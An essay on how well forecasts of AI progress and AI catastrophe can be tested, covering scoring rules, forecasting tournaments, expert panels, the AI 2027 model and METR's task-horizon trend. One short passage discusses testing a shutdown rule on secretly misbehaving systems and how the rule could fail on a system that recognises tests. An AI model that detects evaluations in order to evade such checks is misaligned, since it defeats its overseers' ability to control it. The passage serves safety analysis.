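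The result somewhat supports the view that more thought can make a judgement worse, but the effect is weak in the most advanced models, so it is doubtful that the finding will last. The word "accuracy" also needs care, because Bogdan's uncertain questions include moral dilemmas and forecasts of events that will not recur. No later event can show who should have received a hospital's only ventilator, whereas a flu forecast can be checked against actual visits to the doctor.

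### Applying the results to AI catastrophe

In the contests over investments, customers, flu and banks, researchers could compare predictions with outcomes and see which rule suited which problem. They needed those outcomes to learn that the time since the last event is a good guide to whether customers will buy again but a poor one to who will win Eurovision.

Gigerenzer and Sturm expect 1/N to do well when uncertainty is high, alternatives are numerous and data are few. Gigerenzer's *Why Heuristics Work* gives a more general principle, that the less predictable a situation is, the more information people should ignore. AI catastrophe seems to fit these conditions. That is a reason to expect a complex model of it to have high variance, but it does not identify a simple rule with low bias.

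A baker with no sales records has only a guess. The error is 4 if the guess is 52 and 900 if it is 80, and the baker cannot tell which is closer. A Bayesian baker is in the same position, because without data the posterior is just the prior. People do have some evidence about AI, but they disagree about how to interpret it, so they cannot use it to correct a guess as the baker could use sales records.

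Simple rules for AI are easy to invent, and they conflict. One person might reason that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, so AI will not either. Another might say that nobody should build a machine more capable than people without knowing how to control it. Each rule relies on one good reason and ignores everything else. The first resembles the rule for predicting flu. It has been right every year so far, but this does not distinguish it from forecasts that put the catastrophe in the future. Artinger and colleagues scored their methods by averaging accuracy on events that happened and accuracy on events that did not, but the first cannot be calculated for human extinction because it has never happened.

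A decision rule such as 1/N has the same problem. A foundation could divide its money equally among ten approaches to making AI safe without estimating how promising each one is. This would be sensible if the approaches were about equally good, as many investment funds are. If nine were useless, the foundation would waste 90 percent of the money and might never find out.

Gigerenzer describes three ways people come to use suitable heuristics. They learn from their own successes and failures, they learn from others (as medical students learn which symptoms to check first), or they inherit tendencies that helped their ancestors survive. None of these can have produced a tested rule for avoiding extinction by AI. People can borrow rules from other fields, such as engineering or the control of dangerous diseases, but they have to judge whether AI is similar enough, which is the same difficulty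 forecasters face when they choose a reference class.

Carlsmith's estimate multiplies six probabilities, and nobody can check any of them against a record of similar cases. If each were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors were independent, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Nobody knows whether a single overall guess would be more accurate, because nobody has measured the errors in such guesses either. Parpart and colleagues' result suggests that some mixture of a simple rule and a detailed model might be better than both, but finding the right mixture requires a record of outcomes, which is missing here.

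People can still test rules for parts of the problem that repeat. Doctors at a Michigan hospital used to send about 90 percent of patients with suspected heart disease to the coronary care unit. Researchers designed a decision tree with a few yes-or-no questions that predicted heart attacks more accurately than the doctors or a complicated regression model. They could show this because the hospital saw many patients and found out which of them had heart attacks. Developers could similarly test a rule for when to shut down a suspicious AI system by running it many times on systems they had secretly trained to misbehave. A simple trend line for AI capabilities is testable too.

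A rule that passes such tests may fail later if AI systems change. In experiments that Gigerenzer cites, people were fairly good at choosing a heuristic for a new situation, but once it became a habit, they tended to keep using it after the experimenter changed the environment. A shutdown rule that works on systems unable to recognise a test could become a habit in the same way, and it would fail on the first system that can recognise one.

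## Forecasting tournaments: how well do stated probabilities perform?

Researchers can test stated probabilities against many outcomes, much as a hospital can test a decision tree on many patients. They ask many people many questions about the near future, wait for the outcomes and score the forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has organised contests like this since the 1980s, mostly about world politics. In 2022 he and his colleagues tried the method on questions about human extinction.

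### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25, as accelxr notes in *Automated Oracle*.

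The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast of rain scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better.

Both rules reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the chance of rain is really 20 percent, a forecaster who says so can expect a Brier score of 0.16, while one who says 10 or 30 percent can expect 0.17. The rules differ most in how they treat small probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.01 percent, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.9998), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who had said zero would score minus infinity, which no later scores could offset.

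### World politics over a year or two

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the most successful team and called its most accurate members superforecasters. The questions had clear answers and deadlines, usually within a year, but many concerned events without close precedents. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the examples of Greece leaving the euro and Iran complying with its 2015 nuclear agreement.

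The superforecasters were well calibrated, and as a group they stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a newer and much larger analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

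A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If one question in ten resolves as "yes", someone who answers 10 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A harder test is whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this by rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to a few levels that correspond to common expressions of likelihood, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals.

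The loss from rounding any one forecast is small. For example, rounding a well-founded 12 percent to 7.5 percent worsens the expected Brier score by 0.045², or about 0.002. But Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse scales discard the most information from the most accurate forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events.

Verbal estimates can also mislead the people who act on them. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described the plan's chances as "fair". Friedman and colleagues cite an account in which a General Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures, because others had misunderstood "fair".

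These results count against Yudkowsky's early advice not to turn a feeling into a number. Whether Greece would leave the euro was a large-world question, because nobody could have listed everything that might push it out. The forecasters relied heavily on judgement, but their numbers still contained information that words would have lost. Friedman and colleagues conclude that explicit probabilities are justifiable "even in domains as complex as world politics", which is fair for questions that resolve soon. The superforecasters earned their reputation over horizons of up to about two years, and Tetlock himself doubted that forecasts much further ahead would be useful.

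### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains why an ordinary forecasting tournament works poorly for existential risk. Forecasters would wait decades for feedback, and nobody knows which near-term events are good proxies for distant ones. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament designed to get around these problems.

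The tournament's 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The 172 questions ranged from the state of technology in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

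The organisers could reward accuracy on the short-term questions, but they could not wait until 2100 to reward it on the distant ones. For those, they offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. Rewarding people for predicting one another is called reciprocal scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some practical settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It relies on two assumptions, that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both in the case of AI extinction. More effort may uncover no useful evidence, and later forecasters can now copy the tournament's published medians, so future estimates might converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

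The participants' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.25% | Close to 0 |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Upper quartile | 12% | 1% |

The two groups also differed about the danger from all causes combined, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe (an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity) by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. In percentage points, they disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general sense of humanity's fragility influenced all three estimates.

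The wording of the question may also have mattered. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction probabilities about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already considered the subject and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter, because the AI experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters'.

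### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce agreed estimates. But Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though the tournament offered money for persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, would find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing weak evidence about the future. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions for which they would never receive an embarrassing score. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones, and overestimated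 how worried others were.

Part of the disagreement may be reasonable, because even perfect Bayesians can keep disagreeing widely when their theories predict the same history. That would not explain why the most worried participants misjudged other people's opinions.

The format probably contributed too. Several participants later wrote that the discussion took place in slow comment threads among mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the subject. About 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out. Better conversations might have persuaded more people, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to worldviews that go beyond AI.

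The experts' 3 percent median may also not represent the views of AI researchers in general. About 42 percent of the experts who took part had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

People who were better at predicting the other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate, because a person whose opinion is close to the middle of the group can predict the group well by assuming that others agree.

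### What had happened by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the forecasts turned out. Some of the AI questions were about three benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

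| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the results gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But this overstates the evidence, because the faster-than-expected improvement in language models affected all four results.

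The same mistake had appeared in a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications. About 70 percent of the final predictions beat a forecast of complete uncertainty, but the final predictions had an average logarithmic score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions about quantities. (Metaculus sets the zero point of its scale differently, so scores can be positive.) AI seems to have been harder to predict than the site's usual subjects.

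Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI results alone are therefore a poor guide to which group forecasts better.

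Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone using the tournament's extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because that advice relied on earlier research in which trained forecasters did better than experts.

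Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant could not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Similarly, using last week's flu figure as a forecast worked better than Google's model. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

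Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat extrapolating the trend. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors people share, and most participants underestimated AI progress.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The test was not very sensitive, since 38 questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill and many of them had nothing to do with AI. Still, the participants' short-term records give no reason to trust the worried ones more than the unworried ones, or the reverse.

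### The expert panel since 2025

The institute has since started a panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the aim as mapping the full range of views about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. The surveys cover both the near and distant future, so some of the forecasts can already be checked against what happened.

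In August and September 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

The wording of this question could affect the scoring. Many panellists who gave low probabilities pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question depends on the award, even a panellist who expected AI to produce a proof by 2027 would have had good reason to give a low probability for that year.

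The panel underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a benchmark's difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level forecast for 2030. One reader pointed out that this meant 5 problems out of 15, only two more than earlier models had solved between them, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

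In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a programming task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

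People on the panel have changed their minds as events unfolded. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months. Four months of argument in 2022 had narrowed differences much less, probably because the participants had few new facts to learn from.

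In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two 2030 scenarios, one where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians alongside the forecasts of four leading AI models.

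| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high if progress is rapid. The experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give more weight to the rapid-progress estimates. But this record is not evidence that 10 percent is the right figure for a world of rapid progress, because nothing so far has tested that part of the forecast.

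The AI models' figures have the same weakness. In July 2026 a model matched the superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark, which the institute gives as some reason to trust such forecasts. But the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how much worse it does on other kinds.

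### Can scoring expose an exaggerated small risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record could not show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never gives a figure below 1 percent. They forecast different sets of events, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, or about a trillion on the Brier score.

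The calculation starts from the fact that G's floor, ε = 0.01, affects only 1 percent of the events. For those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to about ε² (1 in 10,000) and ε³ (1 in a million). Chance has a much larger effect. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts is typically off by:

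√(0.1 ÷ N)

This error becomes as small as F's advantage only when N is of the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. If ε = 0.01, N must be of the order of 10<sup>8</sup> for the logarithmic score and 10<sup>12</sup> for the Brier score.

These numbers are so large only because F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, chance affects their scores equally wherever they agree, and the comparison needs only about 100,000 forecasts under either rule. A tournament of only events with true probabilities below 1 percent would need roughly 1,000 forecasts. G would give every event a 1 percent chance, so about ten would be expected to happen, but only about five would.

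G's exaggeration is also mild, because the events that G puts at 1 percent happen about 0.5 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about a forecaster who says 1 percent when the true chance is one in a million, an error that is much easier to detect. If 300 independent events each had a 1 percent chance, the chance that none of them happened would be only 5 percent. So a forecaster who gives 1 percent to 300 such events, none of which happen, already has a suspicious record.

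Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call systematic exaggeration of small risks undetectable. Detecting it in forecasts about AI is difficult, though, because it is hard to find 300 independent questions that test the same judgement as a question about extinction. A forecaster could estimate the chance of a coup in a stable democracy very accurately and still exaggerate the danger from AI a thousandfold.

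They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upwards. They say the logarithmic score penalises a zero so severely that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. Suppose someone thinks that 1 percent and one in a million are equally likely to be the right figure. Both scoring rules reward reporting the average, about 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But the ordinary laws of probability also give 0.5 percent as that person's overall probability, so the scoring rules have not distorted the estimate.

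### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2022 tournament and later joined Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor but did not address this calculation. She argued that numbers are useful even when nobody can score them, because people can use them to see where they disagree. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1 percent chance and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80 percent chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2 percent.

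The first person's figures contradict each other. A 1 percent chance of the attack times a one in a thousand chance of disaster after it already gives 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total estimate. The example would work if the attack raised the estimate to only 1 in 100,000. The error also supports Hickman's case in a way, because nobody could have found it if the two people had said "very unlikely" and "quite possible".

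Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a repeat of the tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman thinks this is an advantage, because changes in a forecast show how people interpret the news. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February, while some newspapers were still printing confident denials. Russia invaded on 24 February. The three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09, so each revision was an improvement. If the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 1 to 3 percent, we would know that opinion had changed, but not whether the estimate had become more accurate.

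Hickman also suggested that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress may deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to agreeing, since they accept that skill at forecasting milestones is evidence of future skill at the same task. How much a poor forecasting record should change someone's extinction estimate depends on how they reached it. For example, a superforecaster's 0.38 percent might have come from a 20 percent chance that AI surpasses people this century, multiplied by a 1.9 percent chance of extinction if it does. A poor record on benchmarks is a good reason to raise the 20 percent, but raising it to 90 percent would bring the total only to 1.7 percent, and raising it to 100 percent would bring it only to 1.9 percent.

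Scores can justify corrections of this kind and more confidence in a good forecaster's estimate of a nearer and smaller harm. In 2026, for instance, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. People will be able to score those figures, but not the 1.9 percent. A good record on other questions supports that estimate only if the skill carries over to a kind of event that no forecaster has ever had feedback on.

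## The record of AI timeline forecasts: detailed models and simple trend lines

Estimates of extinction risk may never be scored, but forecasts of AI capability can be checked every few months, so they are the closest thing to a test of Gigerenzer's claim in AI. Some forecasters build detailed models, splitting the path to a milestone into parts and estimating each one. Others extend a trend line, assuming that progress will continue at its recent rate without modeling its causes.

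### Early predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often placed it 15 to 25 years in the future. The paper also reported that the experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from past predictions that had failed.

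Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the mistake to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. Their sample also favoured people who chose to announce a date. They seem to have counted a survey from the 1970s as a single prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the other known predictions from before 1980. Most of those surveyed apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so they were right.

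*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a 2014 follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined five well-known cases, including the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. It concluded that models do better than expert judgement and that every kind of prediction should be given with more uncertainty. Five famous cases cannot establish that models do better, but several researchers soon built the kind of model the paper recommends.

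### Biological anchors and semi-informative priors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

For the first part, she used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. A brain performs perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a person takes about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds to grow up, so the lowest anchor was 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The highest was about 10<sup>41</sup>, her estimate of the operations performed by all the brains in the history of evolution. Four more anchors lay in between. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets, which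 gave a median date of about 2050.

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, which would equal 51 years if affordable computation grew tenfold every three years. The answer therefore depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement. In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think a less capable system would be enough. Neither date has arrived, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but a ten-year revision after two years shows that the model's structure only loosely constrained the answer.

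Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors", which Open Philanthropy published in 2021, used much less information. It adapted Laplace's rule to the arrival of AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Laplace's own version, counting from 1956, would have given a 20 percent chance of success between 2021 and 2036. Davidson thought its starting assumption, that success in the first year was as likely as not, absurdly optimistic. One of his alternatives gave the first year a chance of about 1 in 300, based on how often ambitious research programmes reach their goals. After n years of failure, the formula becomes:

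P(no success in the next m years) = (n + 299) ÷ (n + m + 299)

With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, this method gives about a 4 percent chance of success by 2036. Other versions also included growth in researchers and computing power. Davidson's central estimate was 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent.

That forecast is still open too. Because six more years have passed without success, the formula now gives a 2.6 percent chance for the ten years to 2036, even though AI improved enormously in those six years. The formula counts only failures, so a near miss lowers the chance as much as a year in which nothing happened. Davidson offered his figures as a starting point for people to adjust using what they knew about AI, and for that purpose this is more a limitation than an error.

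### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It came with a quantitative model in two parts. The first extended a trend in the length of programming tasks AI could complete, until the tasks were long enough for AI to replace human programmers. The second estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests and added time for the skills those tests left out.

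The most disputed assumption was that growth might be "superexponential". In ordinary exponential growth, each doubling of task length takes the same time, but in this version each took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take 45, so the curve reaches infinity after 50 months.

Such a curve makes today's level of ability matter surprisingly little. Suppose that AI must be able to complete a month of full-time work.

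| AI can now complete tasks of | Time needed if every doubling takes 5 months | Time needed if each doubling is 10 percent faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 66 months | 38 months |

Making AI 60 times less capable at the start delays the milestone by about two and a half years on the exponential curve but only 11 months on the superexponential one.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, argued that the model had too much freedom for its few data points. METR had measured only about a dozen leading models at the time. An exponential line needs a starting level and a doubling time, but this model also needed a rate at which doublings shorten, a probability for each shape of curve, a threshold for replacing programmers and an allowance for AI speeding up its own development. Many combinations of these fit a dozen points about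 equally well and then diverge. titotal, a computational physicist, did not object to the model's size, about 300 lines of code, and praised its builders for being open to criticism.

Even some sympathetic readers disliked the superexponential curve. The essay *The practical value of flawed models* calls it unjustified, and its author had set the curve's probability to roughly zero when trying out the code. Another reply, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data, and argues that titotal was too strict in several places.

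Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, released a new version that addressed some of the objections. He still thought it was the "least bad" timelines model available, and saw value in publishing flawed reasoning that others could inspect and improve. Titotal could not have found the model's faults without the code. But the least bad of several untested models may still be less accurate than a simple trend line, so Lifland's argument supports publishing the model more than it supports relying on the forecast.

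In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own group's scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had given 75 percent from the start, so the scenario was too fast in its first year by either method.

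Kokotajlo's own forecasts moved later and then earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (scenario) | AI automates programming | Early 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | A leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Same | Mid 2028 |
| August 2026 | A leading company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI | 50% before 2029 |
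| November 2026 | Same | Probably in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the move in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the task length he thought necessary for automating programming from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement had shown that one year was the right threshold. This cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

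By August the group thought this was a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they wrote that it was unclear whether any finite task length would correspond to full automation of programming, and that predictions varied vastly with people's views about superexponential growth. They began to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it generates.

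### The length of tasks

The trend used in the AI 2027 model is also the best-known simple forecast. For each AI system, METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of completing a task to the time a human expert needs for it. The system's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

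METR published the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line:

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2<sup>t/7</sup>

The researchers also saw signs that growth had sped up in 2024, and they estimated a doubling time of about four months from the newest models alone. A forecaster in early 2025 could therefore have extended either the longer trend or the faster recent one. Suppose both lines start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 50 minutes, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate to 60 minutes using a larger set of tasks. The 60-minute figure is a fairer starting point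 because METR measured several later models on the same set.

| Model | Seven-month line | Four-month line | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.1 hours | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (reported in November 2026) | 8 hours | 37 hours | About a working week |

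The seven-month line was too low every time. For the first three models it fell below METR's margin of error, while the four-month line fell within it. The last result comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

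The same data allow a rough comparison with AI 2027, this time at 80 percent reliability. A reader in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the superexponential curve on a graph from the project reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes that August. By May 2026, the best result METR had measured was just over 3 hours. Starting from the 20 minutes of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives 1.2 hours for May 2026, and the more recent doubling time of four months gives 3. The superexponential curve was therefore too steep and the long-run trend too flat, while the recent trend was about right. AI 2027's model also gave some probability to ordinary exponential growth, so this result counts against the superexponential curve more than against the model as a whole.

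People who used judgement to adjust the trend had mixed results. ryan_greenblatt, a LessWrong writer on AI risk, had seen fairly compelling arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by the summer of 2025. He accepted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, starting from Opus 4.5's 5-hour horizon, she forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. She had adjusted upwards from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If a working week is 40 hours, METR's November result matches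 her original 80th percentile, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring it to only about 52 hours by New Year. Her first forecast was probably too low, but she may have raised the second too far in response to a single impressive model.

All these comparisons depend on a rather fragile measurement. When METR replaced and added tasks in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Over two years, that changes the implied growth from a factor of 21 to a factor of 48. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It considered any result above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, and the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

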